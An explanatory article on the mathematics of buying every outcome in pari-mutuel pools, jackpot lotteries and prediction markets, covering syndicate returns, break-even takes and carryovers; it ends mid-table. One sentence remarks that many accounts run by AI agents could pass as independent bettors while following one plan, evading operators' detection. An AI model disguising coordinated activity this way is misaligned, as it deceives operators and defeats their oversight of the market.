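# Can AI agents profit by betting on every outcome in pari-mutuel pools and prediction markets?

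## How do betting pools and prediction markets pay their winners?

In pari-mutuel betting, an operator pools all the bets on an event, keeps a percentage, and divides the rest among the people who backed the winning outcome. The entrepreneur Joseph Oller invented the system in 1867, and racetracks around the world now use it. Lottery jackpots work on much the same principle. Prediction markets, which are exchanges where people trade contracts on future events such as elections, instead pay a fixed $1 for each winning contract, however many people hold one.

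In all of these games, a bettor with enough money can guarantee a winning bet by buying every outcome, which is known as full cover. Whether full cover makes money depends on the payment rule and on how everyone else has bet. The bettor could be one rich person, a team with a shared bank account, or a group of AI agents, which are programs that use an AI model to choose and carry out actions, such as trades, for their owners.

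### Pari-mutuel pools

The Association of Racing Commissioners International's *Model Rules of Racing* (2025), a template for the commissions that regulate American tracks, set out the calculation for a bet on the winner of a race. The operator adds up the stakes and deducts its take, the fraction it keeps. What remains is the net pool, and the holders of winning tickets share it in proportion to their stakes:

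payout per $1 = total stakes × (1 − take) ÷ stakes on the winner

Suppose bettors stake $1,000 on a race with three horses, and the operator takes 20%. The net pool is $800, whichever horse wins.

| Horse | Stakes on the horse | Share of the pool | Payout per $1 if it wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $500 | 50% | $1.60 |
| B | $300 | 30% | $2.67 |
| C | $200 | 20% | $4.00 |

The payout includes the original stake, so a winning dollar on horse C earns a profit of $3.

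These payouts can change until betting closes. If someone puts another $200 on horse C in the last minute, the total rises to $1,200 and the net pool to $960. Backers of C now have $400 at stake, and each of their dollars would pay $2.40, down from $4.00. Horse A would now pay $1.92 and horse B $3.20. The new payout also applies to earlier bets, so a ticket bought on C that morning would pay 40% less than it would have before the late bet.

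Betting on every horse in such a pool does not by itself produce a profit. Suppose a new bettor adds $100 to the original $1,000, spread over the three horses in the same proportions as everyone else's money, with $50, $30 and $20 on each. The net pool becomes $880. This bettor holds one-eleventh of the stakes on every horse, so collects $80 no matter which one wins and loses $20 to the take. To profit, a bettor has to spread money differently from the other bettors, and better than they did by enough to cover the take.

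In real pools, the track also rounds the payout down, and the difference, called breakage, works like a small addition to the take. In the worked example in the rules, bettors stake $192,913 after refunds, the take is 18%, and $23,872 of the stakes are on the winner, so the payout before rounding is about $6.63 per dollar. If the track rounds down to a multiple of ten cents, a winning dollar pays $6.60, and breakage comes to $633 over the whole pool.

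Under the rules, if nobody backed the winner, the win pool goes to those who backed the second horse, or failing that the third. If nobody backed any of the three, the track refunds everyone. It is rare for nobody to pick the winner when thousands of people bet on a handful of horses, but it happens often in lotteries.

### Jackpot lotteries

A jackpot lottery is a pool with very many outcomes. In Powerball, an American game, players choose among 292.2 million combinations of numbers, and a ticket costs $2. Everyone who holds the winning combination shares the jackpot.

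At a racetrack, the total bet on each horse can be almost any amount, but lottery players must buy whole tickets, each on one combination. There are so many combinations that tickets are spread unevenly and many combinations get none. Fortune (2022) reported that players had bought 46.6% of the possible combinations in a drawing for a $1.2 billion jackpot, and 36.3% in the drawing before it. In January 2016, when the prize was a record $1.5 billion, they bought 88.6%, which still left about one combination in nine without a ticket.

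When the winning combination has no ticket on it, the lottery keeps the prize money and adds it to the next jackpot. This is the carryover. The mathematicians Steven Moffitt and William Ziemba use a simplified lottery with a single prize, and Moffitt and Ziemba (2017), in *A Method for Winning at Lotteries*, write its jackpot as:

jackpot = carryover + total stakes × (1 − take)

With a carryover of $500, stakes of $1,000 and a take of 20%, the jackpot is $1,300. A single winning ticket pays the full amount, and two winning tickets pay $650 each. If no ticket wins, the whole $1,300 carries over to the next drawing. Part of the jackpot therefore comes from people who lost in earlier drawings, so a lottery with a heavy take can occasionally pay out more than players stake on a single drawing.

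Recent Powerball jackpots show both effects. In September 2025, after 41 drawings without a winner, two tickets split $1.787 billion, or $893.5 million each, according to the Associated Press story *Powerball winners in Texas and Missouri will split $1.8 billion* (2025). In August 2026, a single ticket won a smaller jackpot of $1.04 billion, which was more than either 2025 ticket's share. The jackpot then reset to $20 million, according to the Associated Press story *Winning ticket for $1 billion Powerball jackpot was sold in Illinois* (2026). By early November it had grown to $835 million, which a ticket sold in New Jersey won after 35 drawings, according to *After 35 drawings, someone finally wins the Powerball jackpot* (Boggs, 2026).

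Unlike the simplified model, Powerball has smaller prizes as well as the jackpot, and it pays the advertised jackpot over 29 years. A winner who wants cash at once gets much less ($450.5 million for the $1.04 billion jackpot).

### Prediction-market contracts

A standard prediction-market contract pays $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. Traders buy and sell it until the outcome is known, and its price is commonly read as the probability of the event. *Optimal Market Making in Prediction Markets* (Feil and Nendel, 2026) gives the example of a contract on a candidate's victory that trades at 30 cents, which implies a 30% chance that the candidate wins. The market also lists the opposite contract, which pays $1 if the candidate loses. A buyer of the first contract at 30 cents and a buyer of the second at 70 cents together put up the $1 that one of them will collect.

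In a prediction market, unlike a pool, other people's bets affect the price at which a trader can buy a contract but not what the contract pays. Suppose a market sells contracts on the three horses from the earlier example at 50, 30 and 20 cents. A dollar buys five contracts on horse C, which together pay $5 if C wins. If many late buyers then bet on C, the price rises and they get fewer contracts for their money, but the early buyer's five contracts still pay $5. In the pool, the same rush cut the early bettor's payout from $4.00 to $2.40.

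A complete set is one contract on each possible outcome. Exactly one of the contracts will pay, so the set pays $1. In the horse race, the set costs 50 + 30 + 20 cents, which is also $1, so someone who buys it and waits for the result breaks even. The buyer would gain 3 cents per set if the three contracts cost 97 cents together, and lose 3 cents if they cost $1.03.

Traders meet in one of two ways. The first is an order book, a list of traders' current offers to buy and sell, with the price and quantity of each. A trade takes place when a new order matches one on the list. Each price holds only for a limited number of contracts. If the book has 200 contracts for sale at 31 cents and another 500 at 32 cents, someone who wants 500 contracts pays 31 cents for the first 200 and 32 cents for the other 300. Kalshi and Polymarket, two of the largest prediction markets, both use order books. According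 to Feil and Nendel, traders exchanged more than $500 million on Kalshi's market for the winner of the 2024 US presidential election and about $3.7 billion on Polymarket's.

Earlier prediction markets often relied on an automated market maker, a program that always quotes a price for every outcome by a fixed formula. The program keeps count of the contracts that traders hold and raises the price of an outcome as they buy more of it. The formula is a cost function C, which gives a dollar amount for any list q of contracts held on each outcome. A trader who wants to add a bundle Δ pays C(q + Δ) − C(q). The economist Robin Hanson proposed the best-known version:

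C(q) = b × ln(e^(q₁/b) + e^(q₂/b) + …)

The constant b determines how slowly prices move. With b = 100 and two outcomes priced at 50 cents each, buying 50 contracts on one outcome costs $28.09 and raises its price to 62 cents. Buying one contract on every outcome always raises C by exactly $1, so a complete set always costs $1 before fees.

### Expected return and arbitrage

The expected return on a bet is the average profit per dollar that a bettor would make by repeating it many times under the same conditions. In the three-horse pool, a dollar on horse C pays $4.00 if C wins. If C's true chance of winning is 20%, the average payout is 80 cents and the expected return is −20%, a loss equal to the take. If C's true chance is 30%, the average payout is $1.20 and the expected return is +20%. The pool is the same in both cases, but in the second the other bettors have underestimated C's chance.

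It is easy to overestimate the value of a lottery ticket by using the full jackpot instead of its cash value. Dividing the $450.5 million cash value of a Powerball jackpot by 292.2 million combinations gives about $1.54 for a $2 ticket, while using the full $1.04 billion gives about $3.56. Smaller prizes raise the ticket's value somewhat, but tax and the chance of having to share the jackpot lower it.

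A positive expected return also does not mean a dependable profit. The statistics paper *Powerball, Expected Value, and the Law of (very) Large Numbers* examines drawings in which a ticket's expected value is positive. Almost all of that value comes from one extremely unlikely prize, so a player would have to buy an impractically large number of tickets to be reasonably confident of coming out ahead.

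Arbitrage is a set of trades that makes money whatever happens. Buying a complete set for 97 cents is arbitrage, since the buyer knows both the cost and the payout before the event. Buying every combination in a lottery generally isn't arbitrage, because the bettor is certain to hold a winning ticket but doesn't know how many other people will hold one too. At best the purchase has a high expected return, and it can still bring a large profit in one drawing and a heavy loss in another.

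### Independent bettors

Moffitt and Ziemba divide lottery players into two groups. The crowd consists of bettors who choose their tickets independently. A syndicate is a group that pools its money and plans its bets together, so it can avoid buying the same ticket twice by accident. Moffitt and Ziemba calculate that under some conditions a syndicate can expect to profit at the crowd's expense.

People reasoning about lotteries tend to assume that players pick their numbers independently and more or less at random. Business Insider's *Here's how likely it was that no one won the Powerball jackpot* made this assumption when it estimated the chance of a drawing without a winner. If so, 100 million tickets would all miss the jackpot about 71% of the time. A single buyer with 100 million different tickets would miss it only about 66% of the time, because none of the tickets would be duplicates.

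Players can pick independently without picking at random, and many certainly don't pick at random. In a Canadian lottery in which players chose six numbers out of 49, Ziemba and colleagues found in 1986 that nearly all the numbers above 38 were unpopular, partly because people like to bet on birthdays. Two strangers who each play a birthday still choose independently, since neither knows the other's choice, but their tickets are more likely to match. Habits like this spread the crowd's money even more unevenly than random picks would.

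The designers of these games assume that bettors act independently. Powerball's long odds are meant to produce big jackpots, which grow when drawings pass without a winner, so players must leave many combinations unbought. The operator's own income is fairly safe even if bettors coordinate, because it takes a percentage of the stakes before paying prizes. A coordinated bettor's gains come from other bettors, including earlier ones whose losses make up the carryover. Operators may also find coordination hard to detect, since a thousand accounts run by AI agents could look like separate bettors while following a single plan.

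## Why does buying every ticket beat an uncoordinated crowd?

Moffitt and Ziemba show that a syndicate can expect to profit even from a fair lottery, in which the operator keeps nothing, no prize money carries over from earlier drawings and every number is equally likely to win. The syndicate buys one ticket on every number, so it needs no inside information or skill at predicting the draw. It profits on average because the crowd buys some numbers several times and misses others.

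Cook and Clotfelter published a closely related formula in 1993, in a study of why lotteries benefit from being large, and later writers examined buying every ticket under the name "Trump Ticket". According to Moffitt and Ziemba, none of these writers recognised it as a winning strategy in its own right.

### A lottery with 1,000 numbers

Moffitt and Ziemba's main example is a lottery with 1,000 numbers and $1 tickets. A crowd of 1,000 people buys one ticket each, and a machine picks every person's number at random. The syndicate then spends $1,000 on one ticket for each number. The jackpot is all the money staked, $2,000.

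The syndicate always holds exactly one winning ticket, so its payout depends on how many people in the crowd also hold the winning number. On average, about 368 of the 1,000 numbers have no crowd ticket, another 368 have one, and the remaining 264 have two or more.

| Winning tickets held by the crowd | Chance | Syndicate's payout | Syndicate's profit or loss | Chance × payout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
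| 0 | 36.77% | $2,000 | +$1,000 | $735 |
| 1 | 36.81% | $1,000 | $0 | $368 |
| 2 | 18.40% | $667 | −$333 | $123 |
| 3 | 6.13% | $500 | −$500 | $31 |
| 4 | 1.53% | $400 | −$600 | $6 |
| 5 or more | 0.36% | $333 or less | −$667 or worse | $1 |

The syndicate's average payout on a $1,000 stake is $1,264, the sum of the last column, so its expected return is 26.4%. The top two rows contribute $1,103 of that, so the syndicate would expect a profit even if it collected nothing in the other cases.

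The syndicate's expected profit comes entirely from the crowd's uneven spread of tickets. If the crowd had bought exactly one ticket on each number, the syndicate would split every jackpot with one other winner and only get its $1,000 back.

### Why an uneven spread helps the syndicate

Suppose the crowd starts out spread evenly across the numbers, and then one person switches from number 417 to number 52. Nobody else now holds 417, so if it comes up the syndicate collects $2,000 instead of $1,000. Two people hold 52, so if that comes up the syndicate collects $667 instead of $1,000. The syndicate would gain $1,000 on one number and lose $333 on the other. Each number has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, so the switch raises the syndicate's average payout by about 67 cents. Random picking has the effect of hundreds of such switches.

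The gain is larger than the loss because of how winners share the jackpot. If the crowd holds k winning tickets, the syndicate gets 1/(1 + k) of the money. The first rival winner costs the syndicate half the jackpot, the second a sixth and the third a twelfth, so the syndicate's share follows a convex curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens out.

When the input to a convex curve varies, the curve's average height is greater than its height at the average input. This rule, called Jensen's inequality, applies here because the syndicate's share of the jackpot is a convex curve when plotted against the number of rival winners. The crowd holds one winning ticket on average, and with exactly one rival winner the syndicate would get 50% of the jackpot. Because the number of rival winners varies, the syndicate gets 63.2% on average. The extra 13.2% of the $2,000 jackpot is the $264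 profit.

The computer scientists Kim and Skiena (2021), in *Maximizing the Expected Value of a Lottery Ticket*, look at the same effect from the crowd's side. A second ticket on a number doesn't improve the crowd's combined chance of winning, because it only divides the same prize among more people. What matters to the crowd as a whole is how many different numbers it holds. If people buy k random tickets in a lottery with N numbers, the expected count of different numbers is:

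N × (1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

On average, 1,000 random tickets on 1,000 numbers cover only about 632 different numbers. Duplicates appear much sooner than most people guess, for the same reason that two people in a small group often share a birthday. In Powerball, which has 292.2 million combinations, Kim and Skiena expect the first duplicate after only about 21,400 random tickets.

About 70% of Powerball tickets are random picks from a sales terminal. The terminals don't check what they or any others have already sold. A spokeswoman for the association that runs the game said the system "has no memory of what it previously selected". Kim and Skiena propose that the lottery pair up shops and give each pair its own range of combinations. One shop would sell from the bottom of the range up and the other from the top down, so the two couldn't sell the same combination until they had used up the range.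 The average ticket would be worth more without the lottery adding anything to the prize. But more drawings would have a winner, so giant jackpots would become rarer.

In the 1,000-number lottery, a machine that never repeated a number would reduce the syndicate's expected profit to zero. Moffitt and Ziemba mention this possibility but count it as cooperation, since the players would be coordinating their bets through the machine even if they never spoke to one another.

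### The general formula

The same reasoning works for a lottery of any size. Let t be the number of different tickets, at $1 each, and c the number of tickets that the crowd buys at random. Let m = c/t, the average number of crowd tickets on each number. The syndicate spends t dollars, and the jackpot is t + c dollars. If S is the syndicate's average share of the jackpot, then:

expected return = (t + c)/t × S − 1 = (1 + m) × S − 1

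Moffitt and Ziemba find S with an identity for binomial coefficients, but an imagined second game gives a shorter derivation. In this game, c + 1 people each pick a number at random, and any winners share a $1 prize. Somebody wins unless all c + 1 people miss, so the average payout is 1 − (1 − 1/t)^(c+1). The players are all in the same position, so each can expect 1/(c + 1) of this amount.

Now consider just one of these players. She has a 1/t chance of holding the winning number. When she does hold it, she shares the prize with however many of the c other players also picked it, which is exactly the syndicate's situation in the lottery. Her average share in that case is S, so she can expect S/t dollars from the game. The two ways of working out her expectation must agree, which gives:

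S = t/(c + 1) × (1 − (1 − 1/t)^(c+1))

In a lottery with many numbers and a large crowd, t/(c + 1) is very close to 1/m, and (1 − 1/t)^(c+1) is very close to e^(−m), where e is the constant 2.718… The formula then becomes:

S ≈ (1 − e^(−m))/m

expected return ≈ (1 + m)(1 − e^(−m))/m − 1

The fraction of numbers on which the crowd has no ticket is also e^(−m), or 36.8% when m = 1, as in the example.

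The return depends only on m, the ratio of crowd tickets to lottery numbers, and changes a lot with it. If the crowd buys as many random tickets as there are numbers, a syndicate would expect to earn 26.4%, whether the lottery has a thousand numbers or 14 million.

| Crowd tickets in the 1,000-number lottery | m | Syndicate's expected return | Crowd's expected loss per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.7% | 47 cents |
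| 500 | 0.5 | 18.0% | 36 cents |
| 1,000 | 1 | 26.4% | 26 cents |
| 1,800 | 1.8 | 29.8% | 17 cents |
| 5,000 | 5 | 19.2% | 4 cents |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10.0% | 1 cent |

The return peaks at just under 30% when m is about 1.8. With a much smaller crowd, most of the jackpot is the syndicate's own money, so there is little to win. With a much larger crowd, random picks cover the numbers more evenly in relative terms. When m is 10, the crowd misses only about 1 number in 22,000, and most numbers have about 10 tickets on them. The syndicate still has an advantage, but it shares nearly every jackpot with many other winners.

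### Buying only some of the tickets

A syndicate that buys only some of the tickets may have an expected loss. In the 1,000-number example, with 1,000 people in the crowd, Moffitt and Ziemba find that the syndicate must buy at least 583 different tickets to have a positive expected profit.

| Tickets the syndicate buys | Jackpot | Expected return | Expected profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,001 | −36.7% | −$0.37 |
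| 291 | $1,291 | −18.4% | −$53.55 |
| 500 | $1,500 | −5.2% | −$26 |
| 583 | $1,583 | +0.1% | +$0.30 |
| 750 | $1,750 | +10.6% | +$80 |
| 1,000 | $2,000 | +26.4% | +$264 |

Each of the syndicate's tickets has a 1 in 1,000 chance of winning, and a winning ticket collects 63.2% of the jackpot on average, no matter how many other numbers the syndicate holds. A ticket is therefore worth 0.0632% of the jackpot, so the jackpot has to reach about $1,582 before a ticket is worth its $1 price. The crowd has put in only $1,000, so the syndicate's own purchases must supply the rest.

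A syndicate that buys only some of the numbers can lose its stake to a rollover. Suppose it buys 500 numbers. Half the time it doesn't hold the winning number, and in 36.8% of those cases nobody in the crowd holds it either. So in 18.4% of drawings the whole $1,500, including the syndicate's $500, carries over to the next drawing. Each additional number the syndicate buys makes this less likely, and buying every number rules it out.

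Each extra ticket also adds a dollar to the jackpot, which makes the tickets the syndicate already holds more valuable. The first 291 tickets increase the expected loss, because the syndicate holds too few others to benefit much from the larger jackpot. After that, each new ticket adds more to the average payout than it costs, but the syndicate needs another 292 to break even. It should stop once it has one of each ticket. A second complete set would lower its expected profit from $264 to about $207, because those tickets would mostly take winnings from the first set.

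The 583-ticket threshold exists only because lotteries sell whole tickets. Moffitt and Ziemba also prove that if the syndicate could buy any fraction of a ticket, an equal bet of any size on every number would have a positive expected return. For example, betting 10 cents on each of the 1,000 numbers would cost $100 and make an average profit of about $354. The syndicate would collect the entire jackpot whenever nobody in the crowd won, and very little otherwise. So the advantage comes from covering every outcome, and the syndicate needs a large stake only when the minimum bet is large compared with what the crowd has bet on each outcome.

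### Who pays for the syndicate's profit?

The table of returns shows the crowd losing 26 cents per dollar in the main example, but the crowd would do worse in that drawing without the syndicate. Nobody would win 36.8% of the time, so on average $368 of the crowd's $1,000 would carry over to the next drawing. When the syndicate covers every number, nothing carries over. The syndicate gains $264 of that money, and the crowd gets back the other $104 because its winners now share a jackpot twice the size. The players in the next drawing lose out, because they would otherwise have started with an average of $368 already in the pot.

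This changes as the crowd grows. With 5,000 crowd tickets, almost every drawing would have had a winner anyway, and the syndicate's arrival costs the other players about 3 cents per ticket. The effect differs again in real lotteries, which keep a take and sometimes have a large carryover. *In Search of a Fair Bet in the Lottery* (Grote and Matheson, 2006) examined 34 American games and found that buying every ticket was profitable only in drawings where it also lowered everyone else's expected return.

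### Can the crowd defend itself?

Moffitt and Ziemba prove that, in a fair lottery with no take or carryover, buying every ticket has a positive expected return however the crowd picks its numbers, as long as its members pick independently. The crowd can limit its expected losses by picking uniformly at random, but it can't eliminate them.

Convexity also explains why the syndicate gains when players favour some numbers over others. As a number becomes more popular, the syndicate's average share of a win on it falls, but by less and less, so the syndicate gains more on the neglected numbers than it loses on the favourites. If all 1,000 players in the example picked at random from the same 500 numbers, the syndicate's expected return would rise from 26% to about 43%. Real crowds do have favourites, and *Does it Pay to Buy the Pot in the Canadian 6/49 Lotto?* (Moffitt and Ziemba, 2018) describes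 the cost to players as considerable. The large share of machine-picked tickets limits the effect. Grote and Matheson add that the share of players who choose their own numbers falls as jackpots grow, so the crowd is closest to random in the drawings that would interest a syndicate.

Coordinating in small groups barely helps the crowd. If the 1,000 players formed 100 office pools of ten people, and each pool bought ten different tickets, the syndicate's expected return would only fall from 26.4% to 26.3%, because the pools would still duplicate one another's numbers.

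Moffitt and Ziemba also claim that full cover and uniform random picking form the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither side can do better by changing its strategy alone. When the crowd picks uniformly, a syndicate that buys at most one ticket per number does best by buying them all, and the crowd's best response is to keep picking uniformly.

The claim is correct for the game as defined, but the definition leaves out the crowd's most obvious options. The crowd counts as a single player but isn't allowed to plan its bets. If it could, it would put one ticket on each number and lose nothing. The definition also fixes the number of tickets the crowd buys, so its members can't decline to play, even though they lose 26 cents on the dollar on average.

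People who cared only about money would stay out, leaving the syndicate to buy 1,000 tickets to win back its own $1,000. Moffitt and Ziemba accept this, writing that a crowd can avoid the loss only if it coordinates or decides to "bet nothing", and that betting nothing is the equilibrium for players who value each dollar equally. The positive return at "equilibrium" therefore depends on the crowd having another reason to play.

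The syndicate's return also depends on how quickly other players leave. In the fair lottery, its return falls towards zero as the crowd shrinks, from 26% with 1,000 players to under 5% with 100. Grote and Matheson reach the opposite conclusion for real drawings with a large carryover. Most of the prize is already in the pot, so if other players leave when they hear about the syndicate, it shares the prize with fewer people and its expected return rises.

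### Why people keep playing

Moffitt and Ziemba answer that lottery players aren't trying to maximise their expected winnings. They quote the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who said of emotionally significant events: "What matters is the possibility of winning." In Kahneman's account, the image of the prize excites people, and their excitement grows with the size of the prize but doesn't fall when the chance of winning is smaller. Moffitt and Ziemba add that this keeps people from joining syndicates, since much of the fun is in imagining a win they don't have to share.

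Other researchers give similar explanations. Brown and Ziemba (2022), in *Lotto as Options*, count social benefits as part of a ticket's value, alongside the jackpot and smaller prizes. They distinguish people who wait for large jackpots from those who play all the time, even when the odds are poor. Grote and Matheson suggest that a $100 million jackpot is more enjoyable to dream about than a $5 million one, even if the smaller game is a better bet.

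Americans spend more than $100 billion a year on lottery tickets, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Do People Play the Lottery?*. Grote and Matheson looked at 18,252 drawings between 1986 and 2003 and found that a single ticket was worth more on average than it cost in only 184 of them, about 1%. People still bought tickets for the other 99%. When players do respond to prize size, they seem to respond much more to the advertised jackpot than to the expected return.

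So for lotteries we can reasonably assume that the crowd will stay, especially if the syndicate doesn't announce itself. That assumption is much harder to defend in a pool where most participants bet to make money and keep track of their results. They would notice they were losing and either leave or start to coordinate.

### Expected profit and sure profit

Full cover can lose money despite these returns, so it isn't arbitrage. In the 1,000-number lottery, the syndicate makes money only when nobody in the crowd has the winning number, which happens in 37% of drawings. It breaks even in another 37% and loses at least a third of its stake in the rest. Its most likely losses are $333 and $500, both larger than its average profit of $264.

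Grote and Matheson give an example that is closer to a real lottery. A game has 10 million combinations at $1 each, and a third of ticket sales go to the jackpot and a sixth to smaller prizes. The cash jackpot is $12 million, and other players hold 10 million tickets. A buyer who spends $10 million on every combination raises the jackpot to $15.33 million and collects an average of about $10.59 million after tax, a return of 5.9%. If no one else wins the jackpot, the buyer takes $17 million before tax, including the smaller prizes. If one other person wins, the buyer gets only $9.33 million and loses 6.7% of the stake, and the loss grows with more winners. The buyer is the sole winner only 36.8% of the time, so the purchase loses money in nearly two drawings out of three despite its positive average return.

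A syndicate that could repeat the bet would face much less risk. After 25 drawings of the 1,000-number lottery, its expected profit would be about $6,600, and its chance of being behind overall would be roughly 1 in 100. Buying only unpopular numbers can also have a positive expected return, but is much less dependable. Moffitt and Ziemba cite a 1992 study by MacLean, Ziemba and Blazenko, which found that a player using this strategy, with stakes small enough to avoid ruin, would need millions of years to be confident of a good profit.

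## How much of the advantage survives the operator's cut?

The 26.4% return in the main example comes from a lottery whose operator keeps nothing. A real operator deducts its take from every dollar staked, including the syndicate's. If the take is above about 23%, a syndicate that buys every ticket has an expected loss unless a carryover makes up the difference. Most lottery drawings have a higher take.

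### The break-even take

Let x be the take and a the carryover. As before, t is the number of different $1 tickets, c the number of crowd tickets and S the syndicate's average share of the jackpot. The jackpot is now a + (t + c)(1 − x), so:

expected return = (a + (t + c)(1 − x)) × S/t − 1

Suppose there is no carryover, and let R be the syndicate's expected return in a lottery with no take. It would collect an average of 1 + R per dollar without the take, and collects (1 − x)(1 + R) with it. It breaks even when:

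x = R/(1 + R)

Moffitt and Ziemba don't calculate the break-even take, the operator's cut that would reduce the expected profit to zero, but it follows from their formula. When the crowd holds one ticket per number, the expected return before the cut (R) is 26.4% and the break-even take is 20.9%. The break-even take peaks at 23.0%, when the crowd holds about 1.8 tickets per number, and falls to 9% at ten tickets per number.

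American state lotteries sold $104.7 billion of tickets in the 2024 fiscal year and paid out $70.2 billion in prizes (Simon, 2026, *Sales of Lottery Tickets Nearly Doubled and Prizes More Than Doubled*). They kept 33% on average. Virginia kept the least, at 20%, which is below the break-even figure. But these figures include scratch-off tickets, which have no shared jackpot and often have a lower take. In January 2024, the Florida Office of Economic and Demographic Research expected the state to clear about 38% of sales on games sold through lottery terminals and 18% on scratch-offs. Those percentages are calculated after deducting fees and expenses as well as prizes, so the full take is higher.

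Powerball has a take of 50%. Under the Colorado Department of Revenue's rules, 34% of sales go to the jackpot and another 16% to smaller prizes. Fortune (2016) reported that 5% went to the shops that sold the tickets, 5% to administration and the rest to state governments. In a single-prize lottery with a 50% take and no carryover, a syndicate would expect to lose at least 35% of its stake, however many people played.

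### How large a carryover does the syndicate need?

The operator has already taken its cut of a carryover, so the whole amount goes into the jackpot. Moffitt and Ziemba prove that a syndicate can expect a profit if:

a/(s + c) ≥ x

Here s is the syndicate's stake, which equals t when it buys one of every ticket. The condition means the carryover is at least as large as the operator's cut of the current drawing. The jackpot is then at least as large as the total staked, so the syndicate does at least as well as in a lottery with no cut.

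A syndicate can also profit with a smaller carryover, because its advantage over the crowd covers part of the take. Suppose the 1,000-number lottery has 1,000 crowd tickets and a take of 50%. The operator removes $1,000 of the $2,000 staked, so Moffitt and Ziemba's condition requires a $1,000 carryover. By the return formula, the syndicate breaks even with a carryover of only $582. With a take of 20%, the condition requires $400, but the syndicate would expect a profit of about 1% with no carryover.

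The table applies the formula to crowds of different sizes. Its last two columns give the carryover as a multiple of the cost of buying every ticket.

| Crowd tickets per number | Break-even take with no carryover | Break-even carryover at a 50% take | Carryover required by Moffitt and Ziemba's condition at a 50% take |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.5% | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 0.5 | 15.3% | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 20.9% | 0.58 | 1.00 |
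| 1.8 | 23.0% | 0.76 | 1.40 |
| 5 | 16.1% | 2.03 | 3.00 |
| 10 | 9.1% | 4.50 | 5.50 |

When few other people bet, the carryover mainly has to cover the operator's cut of the syndicate's own stake. The carryover must be far larger when many others bet, because the syndicate will probably have to share it with several other winners.

A second syndicate can also make the bet unprofitable. Moffitt and Ziemba show that with no take, several syndicates could each buy every ticket and all expect to profit at the crowd's expense. With a take, the carryover may be large enough for only one syndicate to profit. If the 1,000-number lottery has a 50% take and an $800 carryover, one syndicate buying every ticket would expect to earn 14%, but if two did so, both would expect to lose about 15%. Neither can be sure of avoiding this loss unless it knows the other's plans.

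### Large jackpots attract large crowds

A carryover makes each ticket more valuable, but it also raises the advertised jackpot, which attracts more players. If everyone had picked at random, the Powerball coverage figures given earlier would correspond to about 0.45 and then 0.63 tickets per combination in the two 2022 drawings, and 2.2 in the record January 2016 drawing. Sales can keep growing even when jackpots are already large. The British Columbia Lottery Corporation expected to sell about 20% more tickets for a record $68 million prize than for other prizes of $50 million or more, according to CTV News' *BCLC expecting 20% increase in ticket sales for record Lotto 6/49 jackpot*.

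*Finding Good Bets in the Lottery, and Why You Shouldn't Take Them* (Abrams and Garibaldi, 2010) works out when a single lottery ticket has a positive expected return. It first calculates each game's minimum jackpot, which must cover the part of the ticket price that the smaller prizes don't return on average. Mega Millions then sold $1 tickets on 175.7 million combinations, and the smaller prizes returned about 16 cents per ticket, so the jackpot had to be worth at least $147 million in cash after tax, even if nobody else played.

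By the end of 2008, only three of about 700 Mega Millions and Powerball drawings had passed this test, and all three were still bad bets. Abrams and Garibaldi highlight a good bet in a smaller game, Lotto Texas.

| Drawing | Cash jackpot after tax | Tickets sold | Tickets per combination | Expected return on one ticket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lotto Texas, April 2007 | $33.8 million | 4.2 million | 0.16 | +30% |
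| Mega Millions, March 2007 | $175 million | 212 million | 1.21 | −26% |
| Powerball, February 2006 | $133 million | 157 million | 1.07 | −26% |
| Powerball, October 2005 | $123.3 million | 161 million | 1.10 | −31% |

The Texas jackpot was much smaller than the others, but few people bought tickets, so a winner would probably not have had to share it. Abrams and Garibaldi give a rule of thumb for finding such drawings. The after-tax jackpot should be more than 1.4 times the minimum, and the number of $1 tickets sold should be less than a fifth of the jackpot in dollars.

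They also argued that Mega Millions and Powerball would probably never offer a good bet. In their data, whenever a jackpot passed the minimum, sales exceeded the jackpot. With that many tickets sold, the jackpot would have to reach at least twice the minimum to be worth playing for, and someone would usually win it before it grew that large. They estimated that a jackpot would reach that level about once in 22 years. Scientific American's *Mega Millions Jackpot Will Always Be a Bad Bet* reports that Garibaldi calculated a return of −19% for a later Mega Millions drawing with an estimated 380 million tickets sold.

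That prediction is about single tickets, and buying every ticket can be a better bet. Grote and Matheson compared the two across the same 18,252 American drawings. Buying every ticket had a positive expected return after tax in 2,012 of them, or 11%, compared with 1% for a single ticket. One reason is that a syndicate's own stake enlarges the jackpot. Another is that, under the tax rules Grote and Matheson assumed, a syndicate could deduct the cost of all its tickets from its winnings, while someone with a single ticket usually has no winnings to deduct the cost from.

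The opportunities were mostly in smaller games. Buying every combination was a good bet in 37% of Mass Millions drawings and 34% of Kentucky's, but in only 10 of 1,121 Powerball drawings, where the best expected return was 3.6%. Grote and Matheson suggest that news coverage and advertising focus on the biggest jackpot available, so many players in a state that also sells Powerball tickets don't notice when the local jackpot is unusually high. They add that growing sales almost never cancel out the full benefit of a larger jackpot, so a ticket's expected value still rises from one drawing to the next, though more slowly than the jackpot.

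A recent Powerball drawing shows how much the result depends on other players. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported a jackpot with a cash value of $735.3 million. We estimate that buying all 292.2 million combinations at $2 each would have cost $584 million, added about $199 million to the jackpot and won back about $94 million in smaller prizes, based on the game's usual percentages.

Before tax, the syndicate would have broken even if other players bought about 430 million tickets. It could have expected to earn 35% if they bought 0.63 tickets per combination, as in the second 2022 drawing, and to lose 19% if they bought 2.2, as in January 2016. A single ticket would have stopped being a good bet once others bought about 250 million. The estimate leaves out the cost and difficulty of buying 292 million tickets in a few days. It also treats the cash value as fixed, although the lottery's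 estimate of that value depends on expected sales.

### The Canadian 6/49

The 6/49 is more manageable, with 13,983,816 combinations. Moffitt and Ziemba analysed the version that Canada introduced in 2013, which had $3 tickets and a 60% take. Buying every combination cost about $42 million. The take on that purchase was $25.2 million, which the syndicate had to recover from the carryover and the other players.

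Players chose six numbers, and the lottery also drew a bonus number. Matching three numbers paid $10, matching two plus the bonus paid $5, and matching only two earned a free ticket for the next drawing. After covering these prizes, the lottery put 79.5% of the remaining prize money into the jackpot and divided the rest among players who matched four or five numbers.

The table gives the carryovers a syndicate would have needed, in millions of Canadian dollars, if the crowd picked at random and 10% of its tickets were free plays.

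| Crowd tickets | To break even | For a 10% return | For a 20% return | To break even if the jackpot were the only prize |
|---|---|---|---|---|
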